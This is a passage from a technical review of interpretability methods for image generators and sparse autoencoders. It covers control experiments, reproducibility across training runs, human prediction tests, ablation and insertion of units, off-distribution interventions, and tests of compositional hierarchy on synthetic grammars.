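None of these studies tested an image generator, so applying their findings to one is an inference. That inference is weaker for a GAN than for a diffusion model. A GAN's latent vector is Gaussian noise, much like the noise condition in the language experiment, and contains no objects or edges for a random network to pass on. A diffusion U-Net takes in a noisy image, and a VAE decoder a compressed one. Untrained copies of these networks could produce features for colours and edges already in the input, which makes the untrained control more demanding.

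The counterpart of a single-word feature is probably one that tracks a colour or a grid position. To check, a researcher can try to predict a feature's activation from each cell's average colour and position. If the prediction is nearly perfect for a feature that seems to detect sky, "blue, near the top" describes it as well as "sky" does.

### Random dictionaries

A unit's pattern can also look meaningful because any direction in its layer would give a meaningful pattern. An untrained copy can't reveal this, since it removes what the whole layer learned along with the unit's direction. To test a projected pattern, the researcher keeps the trained generator and replaces the unit with a random combination of channels. If $r$ is a random vector of length 1 at the same grid position, the researcher plots $Mr$ next to the unit's own pattern $M e_j$, using the same stored masks. If most random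 directions at the eye's position also give something like an eye, the trained lower layers and the masks produce the eye, and the picture gives little information about the unit.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to learned dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first made artificial activations from known patterns. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 patterns from a set of 3,200 random ones. They then trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, so that a perfect solution was possible.

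When all the patterns were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) limit activity less strictly. They recovered almost none of the patterns, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 patterns. A pattern counted as found if some dictionary vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

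In the harder setting, the most common patterns could be about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Each of the four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the patterns and the others 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered patterns were among the most frequent. The distribution Korznikov and colleagues used implies that the most common 9 per cent of patterns account for about 59 per cent of all activity, so a dictionary can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all the rare patterns. An autoencoder trained on generated rooms could similarly reconstruct walls and floors well but have no feature for lamps.

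The TopK design's advantage disappeared on real activations, and Korznikov and colleagues regard it as a product of the simplified data. The result therefore offers little reassurance about Surkov and colleagues' use of this design for their diffusion model.

For the real activations, they used the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions:

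1. A frozen decoder keeps its dictionary vectors at their random starting values. Only the encoder learns when to use them.
2. A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. Only the thresholds and the dictionary vectors learn.
3. A soft-frozen decoder lets each dictionary vector move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random start stays at 0.8 or more.

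The headline figures for automatic labelling are 0.87 for the partly random versions and 0.90 for full training, where guessing gives 0.5. The soft-frozen version came closest. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7. These are the other results for one design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder | Soft-frozen decoder |
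|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Predicting a concept from the best feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Predicting a concept from the best five | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that the partly random versions match the trained ones, but no single version does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest in predicting concepts but is much worse at editing facts. Only the soft-frozen decoder performs comparably to the trained ones at editing, and its vectors are less random than its name implies. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction still has a learned component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can therefore give it a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any direction. The closest of 73,728 purely random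 vectors in this layer's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with that direction.

With three training runs per version, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for predicting concepts, and in 20 of 30 for editing. Three runs are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as ties. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes a test in which researchers used the features to control a known mechanism by which a language model chooses between two names. A frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries on this test.

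Even so, a label score of 0.90 proves little by itself when a dictionary with constrained directions scores 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. They recommend training all three partly random versions alongside any new design, with several random starts, and comparing their scores with the new design's on each measure separately.

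Their only experiment on images used CLIP, a network that encodes images and text so that they can be compared. They compared trained autoencoders for four layers with autoencoders whose weights were entirely random. For rarely active features, they displayed images at the top of the activation range and at the 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles, so that a viewer could see whether the concept held up at weaker activations. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer than the random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Someone inspecting a generator would do something similar, but this comparison relies on visual impressions without scores.

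A measure should also be tested on a dictionary that is expected to score high. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a dictionary built from the true features, along with a random dictionary and one with shuffled vectors. If a measure can't distinguish the true dictionary from the shuffled one, its score for a real dictionary has no clear meaning.

### Shuffled images and a dense twin

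For the shuffled-image control, the researcher trains the same generator again on altered pictures. What this rules out depends on the kind of shuffle:

- Moving the pixels of each image at random preserves its colours and destroys everything else. Features that survive reflect colour alone.
- Moving the pixels of all images in the same way preserves every correlation between pixels but separates neighbours. Features that survive do not depend on the local structure for which convolution is designed.
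- Exchanging blocks between images, without changing their positions, keeps the contents of each block but breaks the connections between blocks.

Block exchange is the most useful of these controls for testing a claim about hierarchy. In aligned faces, it might put a block with one person's eye above a block with another person's mouth. A generator trained on these images should still learn eyes and mouths, but not units for eyes and mouths that go together, because the data no longer contain such combinations. If its top layer looks as "whole" as before, the original whole-face patterns may have come from blocks that always occupy the same places. The exchange also adds artificial edges between blocks, so some units will probably draw them.

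Someone studying an autoencoder can instead shuffle its training data, which doesn't require a new generator. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) does this with image activations, comparing five ordinary autoencoders with five that have random decoders and five trained on surrogate data.

A dense control network has the same layers, data and training method as the sparse network, but no top-k step. Xing and colleagues found no recognisable patterns in such a network. The two networks should generate images of similar quality, because otherwise the dense patterns may look worse only because the dense network learned less. It also helps to show the dense patterns twice, once on the same scale as the sparse ones and once with their contrast stretched, so that the viewer can judge whether the dense patterns have no shape or are merely weak.

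### Training again

A second training run shows whether a feature depends on the random starting weights. Researchers can train a new autoencoder on the same generator to test the dictionary, or train a new generator to test the claim that this architecture learns such features from these data. The published figures mostly concern repeated autoencoder training, where agreement can be low. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features.

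Counting the features that two dictionaries share requires pairing them first. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives every feature exactly one partner and uses the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. Allowing only one partner keeps duplicate features from inflating the agreement. Suppose the first dictionary has 50 nearly identical eye features and the second has one. If each feature could choose its best match freely, all 50 would match the same feature and agreement would look perfect. With one partner each, 49 of them are left without a good match. A quick way to test the pairing program is to reorder and rescale one dictionary and match it with the original, since every feature should then pair with its own copy.

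Units in two separately trained generators are harder to pair, because the same latent vector gives different images in each. The training method of Xing and colleagues avoids this problem by finding a latent vector for every training image. Both generators can then reconstruct the same faces, and the researcher can correlate their feature maps on those faces. A GAN has no such vectors, so the researcher would have to fit them after training. In aligned faces, two units can correlate simply because both are active near the centre, so the researcher should subtract each unit's average map before comparing them.

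Features that fail to recur across runs may still be meaningful. In the earlier two-part example, one run might learn the eye and the mouth separately, while another learns mixtures of the two. Both runs would represent the same space of images but divide it differently. That difference is still evidence against labeling one of the patterns "the eye".

More training has diminishing returns. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes autoencoders with 16,384 features trained on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of features that almost never reappeared fell early and then levelled off above zero, while the share that almost always reappeared kept growing, but more and more slowly.

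A good label doesn't predict that a feature will recur in another training run. EleutherAI compared label scores with the agreement between training runs for an autoencoder with 32,000 features, and many features with high label scores had poor matches in the other run. Recurrence also doesn't show that a feature was learned. A unit that is active only along the image border may appear in every run because of how convolution treats edges, and it would also appear in untrained copies of the network.

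Features can also be unstable within a single run. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether a feature in a TopK autoencoder still activates when the texts that activate it are paraphrased. Common features nearly always stayed active. For rare features, the probability of staying active fell from 0.65 to 0.50 on average when *k* rose from 32 to 128, although reconstruction improved. Many rare features lie close to the cutoff, where a small change lets a competing feature displace them. Such a feature can look coherent on its top examples and still fail to activate on half of the texts that fit its label.

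A generator with top-k activations has the same kind of cutoff. The equivalent test is to change the latent vector slightly, so that the face stays almost the same, and count how often an "eye" unit falls out of the top k.

### Who chooses the units

If 5 per cent of the 512 units in a layer look like parts, that is about 26 units, enough to fill a figure. Readers who see only that figure can't tell that the other 486 units don't look like parts. Showing a random sample easily solves this problem because readers can use it to estimate the share in the whole layer. If 12 of 20 randomly drawn units look like parts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share runs from 36 to 81 per cent. If none of the 20 do, the share is probably below 14 per cent.

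Because the researcher also knows which pictures come from the trained generator, it is better to have someone else name them. That person should see them mixed with pictures from the untrained copy, the dense twin and the random directions, without knowing which is which, and should be allowed to answer "no clear content". The researcher then compares the share of pictures named in each group. A viewer who sees eyes everywhere will raise the share in every group.

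### What viewers can predict

Predicting a network's behaviour is harder than naming a picture, because a prediction can be wrong, whereas almost any name can seem to fit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tested how well people could predict the activations of feature maps in image classifiers after seeing images that strongly activate them. Some people saw synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting an image until the feature map is highly active, and others saw natural images. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

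People were right 82 ± 4 per cent of the time with synthetic pictures. If they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 64 per cent of cases. The synthetic pictures were therefore useful, but natural images worked better, and people were faster and more confident with them. When people saw only one reference image, accuracy with synthetic pictures fell to 65 ± 5 per cent, which by the same reasoning means they knew the answer in 30 per cent of cases. Natural images were again more informative.

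Natural images were a better guide than synthetic ones in most layers. This held for both experts and lay people, and for both hand-picked and randomly chosen feature maps. Borowski and colleagues had included natural images only as a simple baseline for visualisation methods to beat.

### When a synthetic picture can be trusted

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether a classifier processes synthetic pictures the same way as natural images. They used the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known category. If a synthetic picture for the "cat" unit shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

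For every layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for two images. They rescaled it so that 1 is the similarity between natural images of the same category and 0 is the similarity between natural images of different categories. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The scores rose only in the last third. The low scores extended beyond the earliest layers, where differences in texture and edges would be expected, into layers that researchers associate with parts of objects.

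This check can show that a picture is misleading, but passing it would not prove the picture reliable. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who controls a network can make its synthetic pictures show things unrelated to its behaviour on natural images. They recommend using synthetic pictures to suggest ideas, not to confirm them, and always together with natural examples.

In their theoretical argument, Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function *f* of the input image. At best, one synthetic image shows where *f* is largest, another shows where it is smallest, and both values are known. Without further knowledge, someone predicting *f* for a new image can always guess halfway between these values and be wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other method can guarantee a smaller error.

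A unit with only two inputs, each between 0 and 1, shows why:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = a x_1 + (1-a)\, x_2, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

The unit's largest value is 1, at (1, 1), and its smallest is 0, at (0, 0), whatever the value of *a*. At the new input (1, 0), its value is *a*, which could be 0.01 or 0.99. So we can't tell from the extremes whether the new value is closer to the top or the bottom of the range, even though the function is only a weighted sum. With one input, the two extremes would determine the whole function, because a weighted sum would then be a straight line between two known points.

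The guarantee fails for neural networks in general, and also for functions known to be convex or always increasing. It holds for constant functions and for straight lines in one dimension. If the function is known to change slowly enough, its extremes can at least show whether a new value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. These results describe the worst case, and the 82 per cent accuracy shows that real units are often more predictable.

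### What carries over to projected patterns

These results about synthetic images all come from classifiers, and a projected pattern is a different kind of image because it isn't produced by a search. When the stored masks are fixed, an activation's contribution is proportional to its value. This relationship is as simple as the linear case in the theorem, so the impossibility result doesn't apply within one sample. However, the pattern is not guaranteed to hold for a new sample with different masks, and it doesn't show when the unit is active.

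The check by Geirhos and colleagues does apply when searching for the latent vector that makes a unit most active. In the AND-OR generator, latent vectors nearly always have a length between 8 and 12. An unrestricted search may well end at a length of 30, on which the generator was never trained. The image may then look strange because the generator's layers can be in states that no ordinary sample produces. Restricting the length helps, and one can also compare the activations in each layer with those of ordinary samples that contain the same object.

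The prediction test would transfer almost unchanged. For each of 40 randomly chosen units, viewers see projected patterns from several samples, then two new generated images with the same grid position outlined in both. The unit is strongly active at that position in one image and inactive in the other, and viewers have to pick the image where it is active. Outlining the same position prevents them from answering by location alone. In aligned faces, both outlines may contain an eye, so viewers need to know what kind of eye the unit draws.

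Two comparison groups make the result easier to interpret. One should see patterns from the wrong unit, which shows how well people do using only general knowledge about faces. The other should see generated images with the unit's active region highlighted, which correspond to the natural examples in the classifier study. If the highlighted images help people more, the projected patterns may still explain what a unit contributes, but they are not the best way to find out when it is active.

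With five questions for each of the 40 units, guessing would give between 43 and 57 per cent correct in 95 per cent of experiments. The real uncertainty is larger because answers about the same unit tend to be right or wrong together, so it is safer to calculate it from how much the scores vary between units. The patterns should also come from samples other than the two test images, so that viewers can't match outlines left by the stored masks.

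## Switching units off and on

A viewer who can predict when a unit is active knows which part of the image appears with it, but not whether the unit produces that part. A unit can match a part closely and still have little effect on the output because the kernels below give it very small weights, as in the invented face network.

A feature can also affect an object without being active on it. *DifFRACT* gives an example from the text features of FLUX.1. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", five features are active on the words for the bat, and another five are active on related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing the related features kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 87.5 per cent of 48 images from prompts of this kind, typically turning the bat into a plain stick. Suppressing the features for the bat did this in only 27.1 per cent. A search for features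 active on the bat would have missed the related group.

### Ablation, insertion and the average causal effect

To find out what units cause, Bau and colleagues force them off and on. They split the generator at one layer, so that $r = h(z)$ is the layer's output and $x = f(r)$ is the image. For a set of units *U* at a set of grid positions *P*, the two altered images are

$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\text{rest}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\text{rest}})$$

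Ablation sets the chosen activations to zero, and insertion sets them to constants *k*. For doors, each unit's constant is its average activation where doors appear, with more weight on cells that a door covers more fully. The lower layers then run as usual, without stored masks, so they can respond to the change.

A segmenter measures how much of class *c* appears at the chosen positions, written $s_c$. The average causal effect is the difference between the two altered images, averaged over latent vectors and positions:

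$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Bau and colleagues divide $s_c$ by its average in unaltered images, so that rare and common classes can be compared.

Suppose a researcher tests a set of door units at four positions in pictures of churches. These invented numbers give the share of each position that the segmenter marks as door:

| Position | Unaltered | Units ablated | Units inserted |
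|---|---|---|---|
| Wall with a door | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bare wall | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The effect is 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30, or 1.5 when divided by the original door area of 0.20. Ablation removed 75 per cent of the original area, and insertion added another 75 per cent. A different set of units could remove every door and add only 50 per cent, and its score would also be 1.5. It is therefore better to report the effects of ablation and insertion separately.

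### Searching for a set of units

An object usually depends on several units, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Bau and colleagues make the search manageable by giving each unit a strength α between 0 and 1. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by 1 − α, and partial insertion replaces it with α*k* + (1 − α)*r*. Gradient descent then adjusts all the strengths at once to minimise

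$$-\,\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The search starts with strengths proportional to the units' IoU scores for the class. Half of the training positions contain the class, and the other half do not but would if all the layer's units were set to *k*. Without this selection, most positions for a rare class such as doors would be in sky or grass, where no setting makes a difference. After the search, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

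The penalty is described as a way to find a minimal set, but it doesn't favour a small number of units. Strengths of 1 and 0 form a vector of length 1, while 0.5 and 0.5 form one of length 0.71, so the penalty is lower when the strength is split between two equally effective units. The set is small because it is cut to 20 units, and this cut may leave out units that contributed to the effect.

### What could be removed

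In the clearest result, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units in layer 4 that they had flagged by eye for visible artefacts. FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. People rated the altered image more realistic than the original in 72.4 per cent of comparisons, against 49.9 per cent for the random units. The FID scores come from 10,000 images chosen because the flagged units were highly active in them, so the scores don't describe the generator's ordinary output.

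That choice also makes the random control weaker than it looks. The flagged units were unusually active in these images and the random ones probably weren't, so the two ablations changed the layer by different amounts. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) uses a stricter control in another kind of vision network, with changes that match the ablation in size and position but are unrelated to what the removed block computed. Size alone is unlikely to explain the result for the artefact units, because an arbitrary disturbance would normally make images worse.

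Ablation removed some objects more completely than others. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units per class removed most of the people, curtains and windows over 1,000 images. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows in bedrooms were as hard to remove as tables and chairs in conference rooms. In some scenes, similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows.

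Bau and colleagues suggest that how hard an object is to remove depends on how optional it is in the scenes the generator has learned. A conference room always has chairs, and a bedroom nearly always has a window. But the fixed limit of 20 ablated units could produce the same result. In the living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas, so ablating 20 would leave most of them active. Ablating 40, 80 and 160 chair units would show whether the chairs remain only because too few units were ablated.

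### Veto and compensation

To test insertion, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door units on at a single position in layer 4 of a church generator. A door often appeared when the position was on a building, and its size, orientation and style suited the wall. Insertion worked especially well where there were windows or bricks. The same settings produced no door in the sky or on trees. They conclude that later layers can suppress a door that doesn't fit its surroundings.

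Bau and colleagues also followed the inserted signal through the later layers, measuring how much each layer changed relative to its usual activity. The change grew until layer 12, and it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. This shows that the surroundings affect how the signal grows. The study does not identify which units suppress it.

A veto doesn't need a special unit that forbids doors in the sky. Suppose a lower unit computes

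$$\text{ReLU}(d + b - 1.5)$$

where *d* is 1 for a door signal and *b* is 1 on a building. With both present the unit's value is 0.5, and with either one missing it is 0. An ordinary threshold is enough.

FLUX.1 contains features that suppress others. *DifFRACT* found one that is active on the word "dog" and has negative links to cat features. Inverting it never produced a cat in 36 images of dogs. Suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of the 36 but produced only one cat. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 images. The combined test used different strengths, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a suppressing feature can look irrelevant when tested alone.

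Backup units can look irrelevant for a similar reason. Suppose units *a* and *b* are both 1, and the lower layers draw an eye with strength $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. Turning off either unit alone leaves the strength at 1, but turning off both reduces it to 0. Ablating them one at a time would suggest that neither helps draw the eye.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for such backups in language models. It removes a known set of components, then ranks the others by how much the effect of removing each one has grown. In the example, the effect of removing *b* grows from 0 to 1 once *a* is off. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs to test, but after removing a known set of 20, there are only 492 units left to test.

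Removing more components can even do less damage. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-2 picks the right name from two. Removing the 26 attention heads in the known mechanism lowered the model's score by 4.7, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Some of the other 118 heads must have been lowering the score.

Some apparent compensation for an ablation comes from offsetting effects that were already present before it. Suppose a unit adds 4 to a pixel and also drives a lower unit that subtracts 1. Ablating the upper unit also stops the subtraction, so the pixel falls by 3 instead of 4, which can look like partial repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports offsetting effects of this kind in a language model before any ablation.

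### Values the network never produces

An intervention can also create activations that no latent vector would produce, and the lower layers' responses to them may be uninformative about normal images. *DifFRACT* multiplied some features by −80 in its colour tests. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple geometric case to show that even moderate values can cause problems in the wrong combination.

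Suppose two units' values always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One sample has the values (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Copying the second unit's value from the second sample into the first gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle even though each value is normal on its own. Suppose also that a lower unit computes $\text{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 - 1.5)$. Inside the circle the sum never exceeds 1.42, so this unit is always off in normal use, but at (1, 1) its value is 0.5. If this unit draws an eye, the researcher will wrongly conclude that the upper units produce eyes in normal use.

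Grant and colleagues call such cases "pernicious". A departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, for example because their weights cancel it exactly. A departure that doesn't change the image may still alter the layers in between, so whether it matters also depends on the claim being made.

Setting a unit to zero isn't always safe either. Top-k makes zero the most common value in the AND-OR generator's 4 by 4 grid, but exact zeros are rare with leaky ReLUs. Setting a unit to its average can be worse, because a unit that is 10 in a tenth of images and 0 in the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes.

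*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists several remedies from work on language models:

- copying values from other samples;
- searching for replacement values that disturb the output least;
- using a diffusion model trained on activations to move the altered ones back into their natural range.

Copying unit values from another sample is easiest in a generator, which can produce new samples with little computation. To remove a window, a researcher can replace the window units' values with those from the same grid position in a generated room without a window. Each copied value is realistic, but the combination of values may not be.

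### Swapping groups between samples

In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) call a group of channels modular when every value of the group can occur with every value of the rest of the layer. Copying such a group from one image to another is always safe. To look for modular groups, they make hybrids by generating two images, storing the activations of both, and rerunning the first with one group of channels copied from the second.

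To choose the groups, they start with single channels and measure where in the image each one matters. With $g(z_1)$ for the first image and $g_E(z_1, z_2)$ for the hybrid, the influence map is

$$\text{IM}(E) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\,\big|\,g_E(z_1, z_2) - g(z_1)\,\big|$$

They smooth these maps, mark the strongest quarter of each, and use non-negative matrix factorisation to group channels with similar maps. The method needs no segmenter or list of labels.

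The channels of a VAE trained on CelebA faces fell into three groups: background, face and hair. Copying the face group from one picture to another transferred the person's facial features but left the hair unchanged. Repeating the grouping on overlapping subsets of the maps assigned over 90 per cent of channels consistently. With four groups, the agreement dropped considerably. A DCGAN gave similar results.

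The method groups channels by the region they affect. This works much better on aligned faces, like those in CelebA, because each region corresponds closely to one part of the face. In living rooms, a sofa can be anywhere, so the average map of a sofa channel would spread over much of the floor. The hybrids are also not guaranteed to be natural. Besserve and colleagues prove that copying is safe if the group and the rest of the layer depend on different latent variables, but after a dense layer every channel usually depends on all of them.

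In two larger generators, BEGAN and BigGAN, copying in two successive layers worked better than copying in one. In BEGAN, copying in one layer had no noticeable effect, which Besserve and colleagues attribute to the greater number of layers. This result also bears on the claim of composition, because changing the upper hair group should have been enough if the hair group in one layer worked mainly through the hair group in the next. The lower group probably takes much of its input from elsewhere.

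### An order of control

Yang and colleagues also found a division of labour by depth, but they changed the latent numbers fed to each StyleGAN layer, not the units inside it. To check the result, they asked 20 people which group of layers was best for changing each property. Counting from the latent side, the most popular choices were:

| Property | Layers, of 14 | Share of people who chose them |
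|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0–1 | 95% |
| Objects | 2–5 | 90% |
| Attributes such as lighting | 6–11 | 85% |
| Colour scheme | 12–13 | 75% |

Human judgement is useful here because the automatic score counts decreases in a property as zero before averaging. If a change raises the lighting score by 0.2 in half the images and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half, the automatic score is 0.1, although the change has no consistent effect.

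Some of this order follows from the architecture. Layers 12 and 13 work at full resolution, and the latent numbers act on whole channels. Changing those numbers there can't move a wall or a bed, because too little convolution remains afterwards. This doesn't explain why colour should be hard to control from the first layers. But in one test, when Yang and colleagues pushed the first two layers in directions meant for layout, objects, lighting and colour, only the layout changed each time.

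This order of control doesn't require links between levels. Yang and colleagues could change the viewpoint, the type of room and the lighting in the same image. In a hierarchy of edges, parts and wholes, by contrast, removing a whole from the upper layers should also remove its parts from the lower ones. When Yang and colleagues turned living rooms into bedrooms, sofas became beds and pillows while a lamp stayed in place. One change affected several objects together, but this doesn't show that a representation of "bedroom" acts through a unit for beds.

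### Holding the parts still

The fourth claim says that upper units produce wholes through the lower units for their parts. It can be tested in the invented face network, with its whole-face unit in the 4 by 4 grid and its eye, nose and mouth units in the 8 by 8 grid. For each latent vector, the researcher runs the generator four times:

1. Run it normally, and store the values of the part units.
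2. Switch off the whole-face unit, let the lower layers respond, and store the new values of the part units. If these have hardly changed, the claim has already failed.
3. Switch off the whole-face unit again, but hold the part units at their values from step 1.
4. Leave the whole-face unit on, and set the part units to their values from step 2.

Let *Y* be a score for how much of a face the image contains, averaged over many samples. Write $Y_1$ to $Y_4$ for the four runs. The decomposition that Vaidyanathan and colleagues use for language models then gives

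$$Y_1 - Y_2 = \underbrace{(Y_3 - Y_2)}_{\text{through the parts}} + \underbrace{(Y_4 - Y_2)}_{\text{around the parts}} + \underbrace{(Y_1 - Y_3 - Y_4 + Y_2)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

Here are four invented networks, all with $Y_1 = 0.90$ and $Y_2 = 0.10$, so that switching off the whole-face unit costs 0.80 in each:

| Network | $Y_3$, face unit off, parts held | $Y_4$, face unit on, parts changed | Through the parts | Around the parts | Interaction |
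|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composes the face from parts | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Bypasses the parts | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Needs both | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Has two sufficient routes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.70 |

The simplest version of the test is to stop after step 3 and check whether the face still changes. It hardly does in the composing network, where the value falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. But the value also stays at 0.85 in the network with two routes, which can draw the face just as well without its part units. The network that needs both gives almost the same result as the one that bypasses its parts. Step 4 distinguishes these cases.

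Holding too many units fixed makes the test meaningless. In a generator without skip connections, everything passes through each layer, so fixing a whole layer leaves the image unchanged. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* freezes whole encoder layers and measures how much of an input change still gets through. If those encoders have no skip connections, none of the change can get through, whatever the network has learned. The researcher should therefore also test random sets of lower units, matched to the part units in number and total activation. If holding three random units fixed keeps the face at 0.80, the 0.82 for the part units means very little.

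The classifier score may also miss the effect of switching off the whole-face unit, because a classifier may recognise a face from two eyes and a mouth alone, and holding the part units fixed keeps those features in the image. It helps to also measure how much the skin, outline and hair change. If they vanish while the eyes remain, the whole-face unit produced more than the eyes and mouth.

Steps 3 and 4 combine values that may never occur together, which carries the same risk as the point outside the circle. To reduce this risk, the researcher can copy the whole-face unit's value from another sample instead of switching the unit off. Small changes also help, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction disappears when the layers below behave linearly over the range of the change, as they do in a ReLU generator if no ReLU switches on or off. The researcher should try both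 small and large changes, since a small one may leave the face intact.

No generator study from 2025 or 2026 seems to carry out this test. *DifFRACT* comes closest, because it measures links between features and then suppresses the upper ones. But it lets all the later layers respond, so it covers only steps 1 and 2. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure much like step 4. It compares the full effect of changing the input image with the effect of giving one component the activations it would have for the changed image, while everything else keeps its original values. Starting from a unit in the decoder's upper layers instead of the input image would cover every step except step 3.

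## Testing composition on data whose hierarchy is known

Holding the part units fixed is a valid test only if the researcher knows which units draw the parts, and for photographs that is partly a matter of opinion. One generator might have separate units for eyes and eyebrows, while another has a single unit that draws both together. Photographs don't come with a true list of parts, so nobody can say which generator learned the right ones. A segmenter doesn't supply that list either, because people chose its classes for their usefulness.

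Researchers can avoid this problem by making the images from rules they wrote themselves. Donoho and Stodden's swimmers had known limbs but only one level of parts, while a grammar of such rules can have as many levels as the researcher wants.

### A grammar small enough to count

This invented grammar has two types of picture (X and Y), three parts (P, Q and R) and three strokes (a, b and c):

| Symbol | First option | Second option |
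|---|---|---|
| Type X | P Q | R P |
| Type Y | Q P | R R |
| Part P | a b | c a |
| Part Q | b b | a c |
| Part R | c b | b a |

To make a picture, a program picks a type at random, then one of its two options, then one of the two options for each part. The result is a row of four strokes, which the program can draw as four small tiles of pixels. In the AND-OR model, each option is an AND and each choice between options is an OR.

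The table has ten rules. Each type gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pictures, so there are 16 pictures in all. Three kinds of stroke can form 3⁴ = 81 rows of four. Of these, 36 consist of two valid parts, and only 16 also pair the parts in a valid way. The row "a b b b" is a P followed by a Q, so it is a picture of type X. The row "a b b a" is a P followed by an R. Both are valid parts, but no type contains that pair.

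These counts give the chance levels for a test. A generator that chose strokes at random would get both parts right in 44 per cent of rows (36 of 81) and the whole picture right in 20 per cent. A generator that had learned the parts but combined them at random would get the whole picture right in 44 per cent (16 of 36). A single stroke doesn't identify a part, because each stroke occurs in all three parts.

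### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, define a family of such grammars called the Random Hierarchy Model. A grammar has *L* levels of rules. Every symbol has *m* options, called synonyms, and each option is a string of *s* symbols from a vocabulary of *v*. A program draws the rules at random once and then keeps them. No two symbols share an option, so each picture has only one reading. With $n_c$ types, a picture has $d = s^L$ strokes, and the number of possible pictures is

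$$P_{\max} = n_c\, m^{(d-1)/(s-1)}$$

For the small grammar this gives 2 × 2³ = 16.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a picture's type from its strokes. Convolutional networks one layer deeper than the grammar needed about $n_c m^L$ examples to bring the error below a tenth of its chance level, where $n_c$ is the number of types, $m$ the number of synonyms per symbol and $L$ the number of levels. For a grammar with three levels of pairs, eight types, eight symbols and eight synonyms per symbol, that is 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible pictures. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a substantial share of all possible pictures.

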